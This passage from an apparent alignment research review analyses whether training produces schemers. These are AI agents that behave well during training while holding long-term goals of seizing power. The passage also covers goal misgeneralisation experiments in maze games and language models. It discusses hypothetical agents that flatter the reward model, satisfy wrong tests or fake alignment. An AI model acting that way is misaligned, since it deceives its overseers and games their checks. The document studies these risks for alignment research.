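Another argument for expecting schemers is that their goals can be very simple. An honest agent needs a particular goal, such as writing correct code, whereas a schemer can have whichever long-term goal is simplest. If SGD is biased toward simple solutions, it could favor a schemer over an honest agent that earns the same reward.

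Carlsmith estimates that the advantage is tiny. Any agent capable of scheming would already understand honesty, reward and what its developers want, so the only saving is in how the network marks one of these concepts as its goal. Picking one of 2⁵⁰ concepts takes 50 bits, which is 50 weights in a network of a trillion if each weight stores one bit. If SGD selected for savings this small, it should produce agents with the simplest long-term goal available, perhaps maximising hydrogen, even if hydrogen had little to do with their training, and Carlsmith finds that hard to believe.

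Schemers also need extra reasoning to work out that doing well in training serves their goal and to keep checking whether it is time to act. Carlsmith imagines a network that takes up to 10,000 sequential steps to process an input. If deciding to play along takes ten steps, it uses 0.1% of those available. Even if an honest goal needed a million extra weights, which he considers a generous estimate, that would be only 0.0001% of the network's weights. He concludes that schemers' disadvantage in speed probably outweighs their advantage in simplicity.

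The calculation assumes that the network decides afresh for every input. A schemer might decide once and store the conclusion, or do some of the reasoning alongside the task. Language models that reason in writing can also take many more steps, so a few sentences of scheming might put a schemer at almost no disadvantage unless developers penalise length or read the reasoning. In Mallen's model, a length penalty is part of the reward, so it would break the tie by lowering the schemer's score.

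Belrose and Pope give another reason to expect that inductive bias disfavours schemers. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, but a schemer would have to switch from good behaviour to seizing power because of subtle signs that it was no longer being tested. This argument is more specific than those in the counting debate, though nobody has measured how strongly the bias affects an agent that reasons at length about its situation.

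Storing the conclusion could also change what the agent wants. If a schemer spends all of training earning reward, the parts of the network that connect reward to its original goal may never affect its score. SGD could gradually remove those parts and leave the habit of seeking reward, turning the schemer into a reward-seeker.

### The nearest goal that earns full reward

The arguments from counting, simplicity and speed are all based on comparisons between finished agents. Carlsmith also considers how training might produce a schemer through small changes to the weights, and describes two routes.

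One way a long-term goal can arise is by accident. An agent might become strongly curious because exploring helped it on many tasks, and nothing in training limited that curiosity to the current episode. Once the agent understands its training, it has a reason to score well so that it can satisfy its curiosity later. Developers could try to prevent this by penalising long-term goals before the agent understands its situation. They may have little time, since a language model that has read about AI training is close to understanding its situation before reinforcement learning begins.

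On the other route, training creates the goal because scheming raises reward. Carlsmith calls this the "nearest max-reward goal" story. When the agent begins to understand its training, its goals probably don't quite match the reward. It now knows enough to aim for reward directly, and would earn more if it did. SGD therefore moves it towards the nearest goal that would make it aim for reward. Because so many goals would motivate scheming, one of them may well be close to what the agent already wants. For example, an agent that wants gold coins in this episode might come to want gold coins for all time.

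#### Why half a schemer may gain nothing

Each small change on the way to scheming has to raise reward by itself. Suppose the agent cares about the next h minutes and couldn't gain any power for at least a year. Whether h is ten minutes, eleven minutes or a week, scheming gives it nothing it wants, so it behaves the same and earns the same reward R. As long as h is under a year,

dR/dh = 0

and the gradient gives no push towards caring about the longer term. The slope might not be exactly zero if the agent thought it had a small chance of gaining power sooner, but it could be very shallow.

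A longer horizon isn't enough for scheming either, because the agent also has to connect its future power with its score in training and act on that connection. Scheming may therefore be as hard to reach in small steps as the isolated product x₁x₂x₃. Carlsmith asks whether a tiny adjustment to the brain of a man who mainly wants to spend time with his family could make him devote himself to the distant future. That seems unlikely, because much more than one separate goal would have to change.

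He doesn't think the barrier is decisive. Evolution produced eyes through small, useful steps, though people once found it hard to see how. It doesn't seem to have produced wheels, but wheels may not be much use to most animals. A network with billions of weights may have paths that nobody has thought of.

Training could also get around the barrier if one of an agent's many drives became long-term by accident and started a small amount of scheming. Once that scheming works, SGD can strengthen it gradually, because each increase in its influence over behaviour adds some reward. Since SGD doesn't have to build the first working schemer, the barrier protects less against this accidental route, which makes the route more important.

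#### Which goals are near

Even if SGD can take such steps, it will reach a schemer only if one is nearer than the alternatives. Carlsmith uses restaurants to illustrate the case that one is nearer. If Bob has a hundred Chinese restaurants within ten miles of his house and only ten Mexican ones, the nearest restaurant is probably Chinese.

Having many possible schemer goals doesn't make it more likely that one is close enough for training to reach if they all require the same difficult change, such as extending the agent's concern beyond the episode. If each of 100 schemer goals had an independent 1% chance of being close enough, the chance that at least one was would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. But if they all required the same change, and that change had a 1% chance of being within reach, the chance would stay at 1% however many goals there were.

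Training also tends to leave an agent close to a non-scheming goal, because reward has pushed it towards the intended task, or something close to it, from the start. An agent that wants round gold things could learn to want gold coins, and an agent with a slightly odd idea of honesty could learn a better version. Both changes seem no larger than acquiring a lasting ambition to gain power. An agent that likes human approval might likewise shift to wanting high scores from its reward model once it learns that the reward model exists.

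The case for expecting a non-schemer is stronger if an agent's goals are spread through its habits and patterns of attention. To make the agent a schemer, SGD would then have to redirect all of those habits and patterns towards the distant future and build the reasoning that links that future to the current score. Redirecting them from one short-term aim to a similar one that earns more reward should be easier.

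The agent might start out wanting to write correct code and describe it honestly, because pretraining and early fine-tuning have taught it to act like a conscientious programmer. Learning to flatter the reward model earns it 1 extra point per task, and learning to satisfy wrong tests earns another 0.05 on average. Each habit raises reward without the other, so a greedy search can add them one at a time and reach the patchwork without the score ever dropping. A wish for reward can also grow gradually if the agent already predicts what the grader will like, since acting on that prediction slightly more often earns slightly more reward.

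A local search should therefore reach the patchwork or the reward-seeker more easily than the schemer. Training with only a few kinds of flaw favours the patchwork, while training with many graders, each flawed in its own way, favours the reward-seeker, because all the graders reinforce a single feature that predicts the score. This is a much weaker reason to rule out a schemer that arises by accident. Scheming can arise that way even if the steps towards it don't increase reward, as long as the agent has a long-term goal that reduced its reward little or not at all before it understood its training.

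## A mouse trained to find cheese that is usually in the corner

The arguments about schemers relied on guesses about how strongly training favours simple solutions, but in small games researchers can calculate how much reward a policy gives up and estimate how complex the policy is. The most useful of these games are based on CoinRun.

### From a coin to a corner

In the original experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels. An agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin. Each agent had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated how much reward was still to come to help train the actor.

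To find out what the actor and the critic had each learned, the team made the wall at the end of the level passable. The agent walked through the wall all 114 times it reached it. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. Training on one reward had produced two different proxies, a tendency to move right in the actor and a high value for being at the wall in the critic.

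Other games produced different proxies. Langosco and colleagues rewarded one agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned the colour, though shape predicted the reward equally well. Another agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key before opening the last chest, and sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to grab the keys displayed in its own inventory.

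Some maze agents trained to find cheese went to the corner even when the cheese had been placed at random spots near the corner during training. Following the cheese would have earned more reward, so equal reward for the two behaviors doesn't explain the result.

### A price for complexity

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation in which a learner prefers a simple policy to a better one until it has seen enough data. The explanation starts from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed to describe Bayesian learning in models such as neural networks. A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every setting of the weights and revises these probabilities as data arrive, rather than moving through the space of weights in steps.

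The theory measures complexity by the local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ (lambda). Take a solution at the bottom of a valley in the error surface, and ask how much of the nearby weight space has an error within ε of it. As ε shrinks, that volume shrinks roughly in proportion to

ε^λ

Suppose a model has one weight, w, and the error is w². To keep the error below 0.0001, w must be within 0.01 of zero. If the error is w⁴ instead, w can be anywhere within 0.1 of zero. The local learning coefficient (LLC) is ½ in the first case and ¼ in the second. A weight that has no effect on the error adds nothing to the LLC. So the LLC is roughly half the number of weights that have to be right, except that weights that only have to be approximately right count for less. It makes precise Wentworth's idea that compact mechanisms fill more of weight space.

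For reinforcement learning, Elliott and colleagues replace the error with regret, a policy's average shortfall from the best achievable return. They borrow a rule from control theory to make a policy's probability fall exponentially with its regret. Training for n episodes multiplies the probability of a policy with regret G by about e^(−nG).

Most of those episodes come from other policies, usually earlier versions of the agent, so the learner has to reweight them. If τᵢ is the i-th episode, wᵢ the weights of the agent that played it and g(τᵢ) the amount by which it fell short of the best return, the estimated regret of a policy with weights w is

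Gₙ(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ [q_w(τᵢ) / q_wᵢ(τᵢ)] g(τᵢ)

Here q_w(τᵢ) is the probability that a policy with weights w would have produced the episode. An episode counts for more if the policy being evaluated would have been more likely to produce it. The game's own probabilities cancel out of the ratio, leaving only the probabilities of the actions.

The main formula follows from combining regret with volume. After n episodes, the learner can hardly distinguish policies whose regret differs by less than about 1/n. The volume of weights that close to a given solution is about (1/n)^λ, or n^(−λ). The total probability of the region is therefore proportional to about e^(−nG) × n^(−λ). Taking the logarithm and reversing the sign gives the free energy:

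F ≈ nG + λ log n

In words, the free energy of a group of similar policies is the number of episodes times their regret, plus their LLC times the natural logarithm of the number of episodes. The learner prefers the group with the lowest free energy. Since n grows much faster than log n, complexity can decide the outcome early on, but regret decides it in the end. If one policy is simpler and another has less regret, the preference switches at the critical sample size n*, where

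n* / log n* = (LLC gap) / (regret gap)

Elliott and colleagues predict from this that, in ordinary training, regret should stay level for long periods and then drop suddenly, and the LLC should rise at each drop. Training should therefore move in stages from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret.

The formula also covers the tie in CoinRun. If two policies have equal regret, the terms in nG cancel, and the odds in favour of the simpler one grow as n raised to the power of the LLC gap. With a gap of only 1, a million episodes would make the simpler policy about a million times as probable as the other. This is consistent with the earlier result that an observer can't learn anything about an agent's goal from a million tied levels. With more data, every version of each policy has to be more exact, and the simpler policy has more versions that remain exact enough.

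The theorem applies only when no possible episode can beat the best average return from its starting point, as in a game where every move has a fixed result. That is enough for optimal policies, but for a policy that is merely better than its neighbours, the regret estimates must also satisfy a condition on their variance, which someone has to check case by case. The intermediate stages are policies of this second kind, so this part of the prediction depends on that condition.

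### Three stages in an open grid

Elliott and colleagues tested the predictions on a grid of 13 by 13 squares with a wall around the edge, which leaves 121 squares for a mouse and a piece of cheese. Reaching the cheese on step T gives a reward of γ^(T−1), so with γ = 0.98 a ten-step route earns 0.83. The cheese is in the top-left corner with probability 1 − α and can be anywhere with probability α, where α is a mixing proportion, not a learning rate.

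The team trained a convolutional network with plain REINFORCE, using 9,600 parallel games per update and about five billion moves per run. They tried four values of α, from 0.4 to 0.7, and three of γ, with 14 or 15 runs for each combination. There are only 14,520 ways to place the mouse and the cheese, so they could calculate the regret exactly.

Three policies appeared in order in most runs at α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98. The LLCs below are means over 25 runs, and the average returns follow from the rules of the game.

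| Policy | Average return | Mean LLC | Standard deviation of LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move up or left with equal probability | 0.35 | 28.4 | 5.7 |
| Go straight to the corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 0.49 | 126.2 | 47.0 |
| Go straight to the cheese | 0.86 | 328.7 | 85.2 |

The mouse stayed with each of the first two policies for a long time and then changed quickly. Regret fell and the LLC rose at each change, as predicted. When α was 0, the mouse learned only to go to the corner. When α was 1, nothing favoured the corner and the first two policies did not appear.

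No one can compute the LLC of a large network exactly, so the team estimated it by disturbing the weights. They repeatedly changed the weights at random while pulling them back towards their starting values, then multiplied the average rise in regret by 1,000. An LLC of 28.4 means that the disturbance raised regret by about 0.03, and an LLC of 328.7 means that it raised regret by about 0.33. Small changes to the weights raise regret less for a policy that ignores the cheese than for one that has to compare two positions.

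A better policy also has more return to lose, so the estimated local learning coefficient (LLC) might rise only because the return did. Elliott and colleagues tested whether the LLC was a linear function of regret across 23 runs and rejected this (p ≈ 0.0001). More persuasively, the LLC drifted down during the last stage while the policy hardly changed. Training seems to have produced simpler ways to compute the same moves.

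These runs are also relevant to the dispute between Vendrov and Bushnaq about whether small weights mean low complexity. The norm of the weights rose steadily throughout training, from about 70 to 77. It didn't jump when the policy changed or fall when the LLC declined. At least in this network, the norm was a poor guide to complexity as measured by the LLC.

The team also estimated the LLC using only levels with the cheese in the corner. The second and third policies both score perfectly on these levels, so the score can't distinguish them, which resembles the problem in CoinRun. The LLC estimate often spiked or changed direction when the mouse switched from one policy to the other. Although these estimates varied much more than the ordinary ones, a measure like this might eventually detect a change of goal that familiar tests miss.

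If the example run in the paper had stopped at 2,000 updates, the developer would have had a mouse that goes to the corner. Elliott and colleagues argue that a new stage can replace an agent's underlying method, so the agent's goal depends on when training stops. They contrast this with the common assumption that early policies are less refined versions of later ones.

### How long the simple policy should last

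The first two policies differ in LLC by 126.17 − 28.42 = 97.75. Suppose their regrets differed by 0.01, an invented figure. The switch would then come where

n* / log n* = 97.75 / 0.01 = 9,775

which gives n* of about 114,000 episodes. Halving the regret gap would slightly more than double this, to about 242,000.

The actual gaps are larger. From the returns in the table, the second policy improves on the first by about 0.14, and the third improves on the second by about 0.37. Putting these gaps into the formula gives:

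- first to second: 97.75 / 0.14 ≈ 700, or about 6,000 episodes
- second to third: 202.5 / 0.37 ≈ 550, or about 4,600 episodes

An ideal learner with these LLCs would skip the middle policy and switch from the first to the third at about 5,000 episodes, because the third policy already beats both others by the time the middle one beats the first. Yet 23 of the 25 runs went through all three stages, and a line that Elliott and colleagues fitted to their results puts the first change at about 990 updates, or roughly 9.5 million episodes.

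The difference in timing is not a serious objection to the theory. The formula is accurate only for large n and omits constant terms that could matter at a few thousand episodes. It also does not include the learning rate, although a smaller learning rate would make gradient descent take more episodes. Elliott and colleagues use the formula only for qualitative predictions.

The extra stage is more interesting, but the LLC estimates vary so widely that the evidence for it is only suggestive. Gradient descent can reach the middle policy from the first through small improvements, because the mouse already moves up and left and only has to learn when to do each. To follow the cheese everywhere, it must also move right and down, which the first policy almost never does. REINFORCE strengthens rare actions slowly, as the factor p(1 − p) showed for the raspberry agent. A greedy local search could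 therefore pause at the middle policy, which a learner able to make large changes in one step would skip.

The effect of α supports the same conclusion. Elliott and colleagues expected the mouse to have more reason to abandon its first policy when the cheese was more often away from the corner (higher α). The gap in return between the first two policies does widen as α rises, but on the fitted line the mouse changes policy about 70 updates later for each increase of 0.1 in α. As they also expected, a mouse that discounted later rewards more heavily (lower γ) left the first policy sooner.

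With γ = 0.99 and α at 0.6 or 0.7, every run went straight from the first policy to the third. Training therefore doesn't need to pass through the middle policy to reach the third, and a theory of local search would have to explain when training can skip it.

### The missing account of local search

The theorem is about an idealised Bayesian learner, and nobody has proved that gradient descent behaves like one. Elliott and colleagues acknowledge that a full theory must still account for the role of local, gradient-based, random optimisation. This is the main gap when asking whether small steps restrict what a system can come to value.

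The difficulty predates the application to reinforcement learning. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) notes that most results in singular learning theory concern Bayesian inference and that SGD need not find the most probable weights, but it still treats the theory as a useful guide to experiments. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) says there is little reason in advance to expect SGD to prefer the simplest solutions. There are proofs of this preference for one special class of models.

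The gap is narrower under some conditions. If steps and batches are small, the random noise in SGD can make the weights visit each region, in the long run, about as often as its probability under a version of the Bayesian posterior (the learner's updated probabilities). *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) sets out the assumptions, including that the noise changes slowly across weight space and is roughly equally strong in every direction. Elliott and colleagues trained with the Adam optimiser and large batches, so their runs don't obviously meet these conditions.

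Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, come closer to including the path training takes. They model the late stages of SGD as diffusion through a porous material with some regions that are hard to enter. They find that, with reasonable settings, SGD settles locally into a modified Bayesian posterior that accounts for which weights it can reach, and their experiments on several models and datasets support this. If they are right, simplicity matters among the solutions SGD can reach. A forecaster would still have to work out which motives training can reach, which is largely what the disputes about reward-seekers and schemers were about.

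In practice, researchers treat the weights around each point on the training path as a separate small Bayesian model, which *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) calls a local Bayesian model. This lets them measure how complex the network is at that point. Predicting where training will go next requires a further assumption about how SGD moves.

The stages don't show which theory is right, because Abbe and colleagues' work on leaps also predicts long plateaus and sudden drops. In their account, the search stalls because the slope is almost flat, regardless of what a Bayesian learner would prefer. A rising LLC is a more specific prediction, but a network that adds one piece of a solution at a time would probably become more complex under any theory. The experiment is good evidence that simple policies come first in this game, but weaker evidence that the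 free energy formula explains why.

### Training against the worst case

If the mouse learns to go to the corner because the cheese is rarely anywhere else, a developer could search for levels that expose the problem. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove that the choice of training objective matters here. They call a level distinguishing if a policy that is perfect for the proxy goal can fall more than some amount C short of the best return for the true goal. Let α be the fraction of training levels that are distinguishing, and β the fraction of levels in later use that are distinguishing.

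Their first theorem concerns ordinary training, which aims for a high average return. Real training stops short of the optimum, so they suppose that it may find any policy within ε of the best average. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and α ≤ ε, one such policy pursues the proxy perfectly and falls more than βC short in later use. The policy constructed in the proof follows the proxy everywhere. It loses nothing on ordinary levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α. If 1% of training levels are distinguishing, the policy loses at most 0.01 on average in training. If every later level is distinguishing and C is 0.5, it loses more than 0.5 on average in later use.

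This shows that goal misgeneralisation is possible, but not that training will produce the bad policy rather than a good one with a similar score. That depends on inductive bias, which the theorem omits by design. The free energy formula describes that bias for an ideal learner. In the open grid, the regret gap between the corner policy and the cheese policy is about 0.62α. If the LLC gap stayed at 202.5, an ideal learner would switch to following the cheese at about 34,000 episodes for α = 0.1 and about 5 million for α = 0.001. It would always switch eventually, but a finite training run might end first.

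The second theorem concerns a different objective, called minimax expected regret. An adversary chooses the levels on which the agent's regret is highest, and training looks for the policy that does best against this adversary:

minimise over policies π: max over level mixtures Λ of G(π; Λ)

If the agent can see the whole level, some policy is optimal in every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε on every mixture of levels, including the one it meets in later use. The proxy-following policy doesn't meet this bound if ε is less than C, because the adversary would show it only distinguishing levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that any policy that stays within ε of the best return on every possible mixture must be a solution of this kind.

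The adversary has to maximise regret, since minimising the agent's return would not work as well. An adversary that minimised return could choose mazes in which walls cut the cheese off completely. Every policy scores zero in those mazes, so they involve no regret and the agent would learn nothing about cheese from them.

#### What happened in three games

The experiments used three games set in mazes with random walls. In the first, the cheese was usually in the top-left corner. In the second, it was usually on a dish, and the network received the dish's position six times to make the dish easier to learn from. The third was a version of keys and chests, with 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in distinguishing levels. The share of distinguishing levels ranged from one in 100,000 to one in ten, with additional runs in which none or all of the levels were distinguishing.

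Agents trained in the ordinary way, on randomly drawn levels, followed the proxy unless enough of those levels distinguished it from the goal. The share needed was around 10% in the corner game and the keys and chests game, and around 1% in the dish game. In CoinRun, 2% had been enough for a large improvement. Much longer training made agents slightly more robust in the dish game, which matches the direction of the effect predicted by the free energy formula but not its strength.

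Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared this with two methods that approximate the adversary. One stores levels on which the agent has shown high regret and trains on them again. The other also creates new levels by slightly changing the stored ones. In the corner game, every version of these methods taught the mouse to follow the cheese when only 1% of the original levels were distinguishing, and some worked at even lower shares.

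Both methods need an estimate of the best possible return on each level. When the researchers calculated this exactly, the level-editing method was very robust in all three games, even with only one distinguishing level in 100,000. With no distinguishing levels, it could succeed only if its edits could create some, for instance by moving the cheese.

Without the exact calculation, the methods estimated regret using the best return that any version of the agent had achieved on the level. This worked badly in the keys and chests task because an agent rarely gets a high return by chance when there are only three chests. The adversary therefore underestimated the regret on the most revealing levels, and the level-editing method did worse than ordinary training.

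The second theorem guarantees the right behaviour if training comes close to the minimax solution, but gradient descent still has to get there in small steps, against an adversary that finds levels by sampling and editing. The guarantee can also weaken when the agent cannot see everything about its level.

The method relies on the reward being correct even in unusual cases, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge. In their mazes it always is, because the mouse should always get the cheese. In the earlier coding example, an agent that wanted correct code lost points only where the tests were wrong or flattery earned points. An adversary searching for high regret would give the agent those tasks and so train it to satisfy the wrong tests.

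## Maze agents trained on two goals in turn

The mouse in the open grid trained on one reward throughout, but developers usually train a language model in several stages. Each stage has its own data and measure of success, and starts from the previous stage's final weights. The model's final goals may therefore depend on goals that training stopped rewarding long ago. Brown and Young studied a small version of this problem by training maze agents to reach one object and then another. They tried to predict from this history what each agent would prefer in mazes unlike those it was trained on.

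### The mazes and the test

Each maze is a grid of 8 by 8 squares with walls in random places. The agent sees it as a picture, earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal object and loses 0.1 for every other move. The goal is a black, red or blue cross, diamond, plus or ring, which makes 12 possible goals. One agent trained on each of these for 3 million moves. Eight copies of each agent then trained for another 3 million moves, each on a different red or black goal. That added 96 agents, for a total of 108. A blue second goal would only have repeated the red results, because the network receives red and blue through separate channels. Brown and Young later added 190 agents, including some trained with a distractor, an object in the maze that earns nothing.

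Each test maze held two objects. Adding one new colour, green, and two new shapes brought the number of objects to 24, which can form 276 pairs. Every agent played 100 mazes with each pair, and the team recorded how often the agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 moves.

Nothing in training required these choices to fit together. An agent could have preferred a green ring to a black plus, the plus to a blue cross, and the blue cross to the green ring. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that

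P(A over B) = σ(score of A − score of B)

where σ again squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If this holds, 24 scores are enough to describe all 276 choices. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and predicted the rest. Leaving out near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.7% of the held-out pairs.

Mini and colleagues took one network's switching between cheese and corner as evidence that it had several goals. The newer result shows that an agent trained on two goals in turn can still rank objects fairly consistently. It doesn't settle whether such an agent has one objective or many, because an object's score could be the sum of separate attractions to red, to crosses and to rings.

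### What the first goal leaves behind

Averaging the scores of all objects that share a colour or a shape shows how much an agent values that feature. An agent trained only on a red cross valued crosses much more than red things, while one trained only on a red diamond valued red strongly and diamonds weakly. Colour and shape predicted the reward equally well in both cases, a tie like the one in CoinRun, so inductive bias determined which feature the agent valued more. Agents usually valued shape more than colour. Crosses were the most salient feature, meaning the one agents most readily learned to value, and black, which is also the colour of the walls, was the least salient.

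Values from the first stage persisted. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. The second stage neither rewarded nor penalised these preferences, because its mazes contained no blue objects or diamonds.

The results were different when the two goals shared a feature. When an agent trained on a red diamond was then trained on a red cross, its preference for red grew stronger, and it came to value crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Its existing value for red had inhibited the new value for crosses. Some agents' reward did not drop when the goal changed, because they already pursued a feature of the new object. Training does little to correct an agent that is already succeeding, so the agent is less likely to learn what else distinguishes the goal.

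Inhibition makes the order of training matter. When two goals shared a feature, agents trained on the cross second often valued crosses much less than agents trained on it first. Reversing the order had no strong effect when the goals shared no features.

### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young explain these effects with a method they call latent policy gradients. It simulates training on ten latent variables, as many as there are colours and shapes, instead of the network's 4.8 million weights.

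Let φ be a list with a 1 for each feature an object has and a 0 for each feature it lacks. The object's value to the agent is

v = φ · Sw

Here w is the list of latent variables, and S is a table of saliences, which determine how readily each feature gains value and how strongly training on one feature affects the others. If the object is alone in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability p = σ(v).

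Training then increases

J = p + τh(p)

where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). This second term is largest when p is ½, so it favours some indecision and stops v from growing forever. The constant τ (tau) sets its strength. The slope of J is

∇J = (1 − τv) · p(1 − p) · Sᵀφ

The factor p(1 − p) is the same one that slowed the learning of rare actions in REINFORCE. The last factor, Sᵀφ, depends only on the goal's features and their saliences, so every step of a stage without distractors moves w along the same line. w stops moving when v reaches the target value, 1/τ.

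A second stage starts from the w that the first one left. If it runs until the new goal has its target value, the result is

w_new = w + [(1/τ − v) / |Sᵀφ|²] Sᵀφ

The update moves w along the goal's direction, just far enough to raise the goal's value to the target. All the settings of w that give the goal its target value lie on a plane (in ten dimensions, a hyperplane). The update projects w onto this plane, meaning it moves w to the nearest point on it.

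The latent model makes precise the prediction that training reaches the motive nearest the starting point. It defines nearness as the ordinary distance between settings of w, whereas Carlsmith's version had no independent measure of nearness. Researchers can estimate S from one set of agents and use it to make predictions about others.

#### A worked example

Suppose that all features are equally salient, that training on one doesn't change the value of any other, that every value starts at 0, and that the target value is 4. The agent trains first on a red cross. The object's two features share the increase from 0 to 4 equally, so red and cross each get 2.

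Next the agent trains on a red diamond. This object already has a value of 2 because it is red, which is 2 short of the target, so red and diamond each gain 1. The agent ends with red at 3, cross at 2 and diamond at 1. A red cross is now worth 5 and a red diamond 4, so the agent still prefers the object it trained on first and would choose it about 73% of the time.

A memoryless model, which considers only the last stage, predicts the opposite. Training on the diamond alone gives red 2 and diamond 2, so the red diamond is worth 4 and the red cross only 2, and the agent should choose the diamond about 88% of the time. Two other assumptions give different answers again:

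| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond | Value of red cross | Value of red diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross, then red diamond | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Both goals at once | 2.67 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 4 | 4 |
| Red diamond only | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

A developer watching the second stage would see no sign of the old preference, because the mazes in that stage never offer a choice of goals. The agent goes to the red diamond about 98% of the time when it is the only goal available.

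The example reproduces most of the effects found in the mazes. Cross keeps its value through the second stage (persistence), red gains from being in both goals (strengthening), and diamond gets 1 instead of 2 (inhibition). If the goals had shared no feature, each of the four features would have ended at 2 in either order.

Psychologists call this kind of inhibition blocking. A dog that has learned to expect food after a light learns little about a bell that later accompanies the light, because the light already predicts the food. The Rescorla–Wagner model of conditioning, which inspired the method, explains blocking in much the same way.

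The fitted saliences are less tidy than those in the example. If values start at zero, about two thirds of a red cross's value goes to its shape, but slightly more than half of a red diamond's value goes to its colour, in line with the preferences of the one-stage agents. With these saliences and a target of 4, training on the red cross and then the red diamond gives red 2.9, cross 2.3 and diamond 1.1, so the red cross still has the higher total value. But the fitted target value is only about 1.4, which shrinks all the differences and lowers the predicted preference for the red cross to about 60%.

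### History matters more than order

Brown and Young fitted one set of 57 constants (55 saliences, τ and a common starting value) to all 298 agents. They compared their method with several alternatives, including a memoryless model and a "simultaneous" model that ignores the order of the stages. The loss in the table is the average KL divergence between predicted and observed choices, so lower is better.

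| Model | Loss on all agents | Loss on two-stage agents, fitted only to one-stage agents | Correct about the preferred object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 | 87.7% |
| Order ignored | 0.153 | 0.202 | 87.1% |
| Last stage only | 0.204 | 0.264 | 77.3% |
| Equal chance of every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 | – |

The accuracy figures leave out near-ties. When the team also set aside the episodes that ended at neither object, the method's accuracy was 79.0%.

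A model that treats an object's value as the sum of its features' values cannot get the loss on all agents below 0.125. Latent policy gradients close 89% of the gap between the equal-chance baseline and that limit, compared with 88% for the model that ignores order and 67% for the memoryless model. Knowing which goals an agent has trained on therefore improves a forecast a lot, but also knowing which came first adds very little. Leaving out the spill-over between features raised the loss to 0.177, a much larger increase than ignoring order caused.

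The choice of training histories may be part of the reason. In the simple version of the model, order matters only when the two goals share exactly one feature, as they do for only 40 of the 96 original two-stage agents. The model that ignores order can also compensate by adjusting its saliences.

That second advantage is absent from the column for models fitted only to one-stage agents. With a single stage there is no order to ignore and nothing to forget, so the three models should end up with nearly the same constants, and the test depends on how they combine stages. Ignoring order then worsens predictions about eight times as much as it did on the full data, though still far less than ignoring the first stage does. Brown and Young conclude that order effects are real but account for a fairly small part of the variation, and they suggest that their model may not yet capture them fully.

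The experiment used one network design, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with at most two training stages. Each training history was run with only one random seed, so separating the effects of history from chance in any one agent would require repeated runs. The strong role of shape probably reflects a known bias of convolutional networks. The method requires a list of the features that matter, which is easy to write for coloured shapes but much harder for an agent that reads and writes.

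### Two preferences in turn

In the closest counterpart in language models, *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on two preferences in turn, such as harmlessness and helpfulness, and repeated the training in the opposite order. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. They measured each preference by a margin, which is how much more the model favours the better answers than it did before any of this training.

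On one dataset, the harmlessness margin fell by 24% when helpfulness training followed. In the opposite order, the helpfulness margin fell by 69%. That looks like a large effect of order, but the final margins tell a different story:

| Preferences A and B | Final margins, A then B | Final margins, B then A |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness and helpfulness (HH-RLHF data) | 0.71 and 0.28 | 0.61 and 0.23 |
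| Verbosity and coherence | 3.78 and 1.02 | 3.78 and 0.72 |
| Harmlessness and helpfulness (PKU-SafeRLHF data) | 16.93 and 1.58 | 13.18 and 1.23 |
| Instruction-following and honesty | 15.11 and 13.57 | 15.75 and 13.11 |

In the first row, helpfulness ended up weak whether it was trained first or second. In all four pairs, the model turned out roughly the same in either order, which is about what the maze results would lead us to expect.

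Other parts of the latent model carry over less well. Training on instruction-following alone raised the honesty margin to 7.5, more than the 5.3 that honesty training alone produced. The two preferences evidently have a lot in common, as two red goals do. But honesty training then raised the margin to 13.6, so the shared part didn't inhibit the rest.

The fading of harmlessness and helpfulness is also hard to explain. Bhandari and colleagues found that the gradients for the new preference were almost at right angles to those for the old one. In the latent model, a step at right angles to an old goal's direction leaves that goal's value unchanged. Bhandari and colleagues suggest less direct causes, such as general drift in the weights, but they measured only the added weights they trained (about 1% of the model's total).

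### Does early training leave a lasting mark?

Later stages of language model training often change expressed values surprisingly little. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the stances that Llama and Qwen models took on topics such as immigration in *Value Drifts*. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, set these stances quickly. One model trained on real chat transcripts became much more neutral on immigration, with most of the change in the first 9% of supervised fine-tuning. Preference training on two popular datasets then changed the stances very little.

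The preferred and rejected answers in those datasets mostly expressed similar values, so there was little pressure to change. When Bhatia and colleagues built pairs that took opposite sides, DPO shifted the model's stances. It strongly amplified a stance the model already leaned towards, but moved the model only part of the way towards one it had rarely taken. Some of this persistence is deliberate, because DPO compares the model with a frozen earlier copy and limits how far it moves from that copy.

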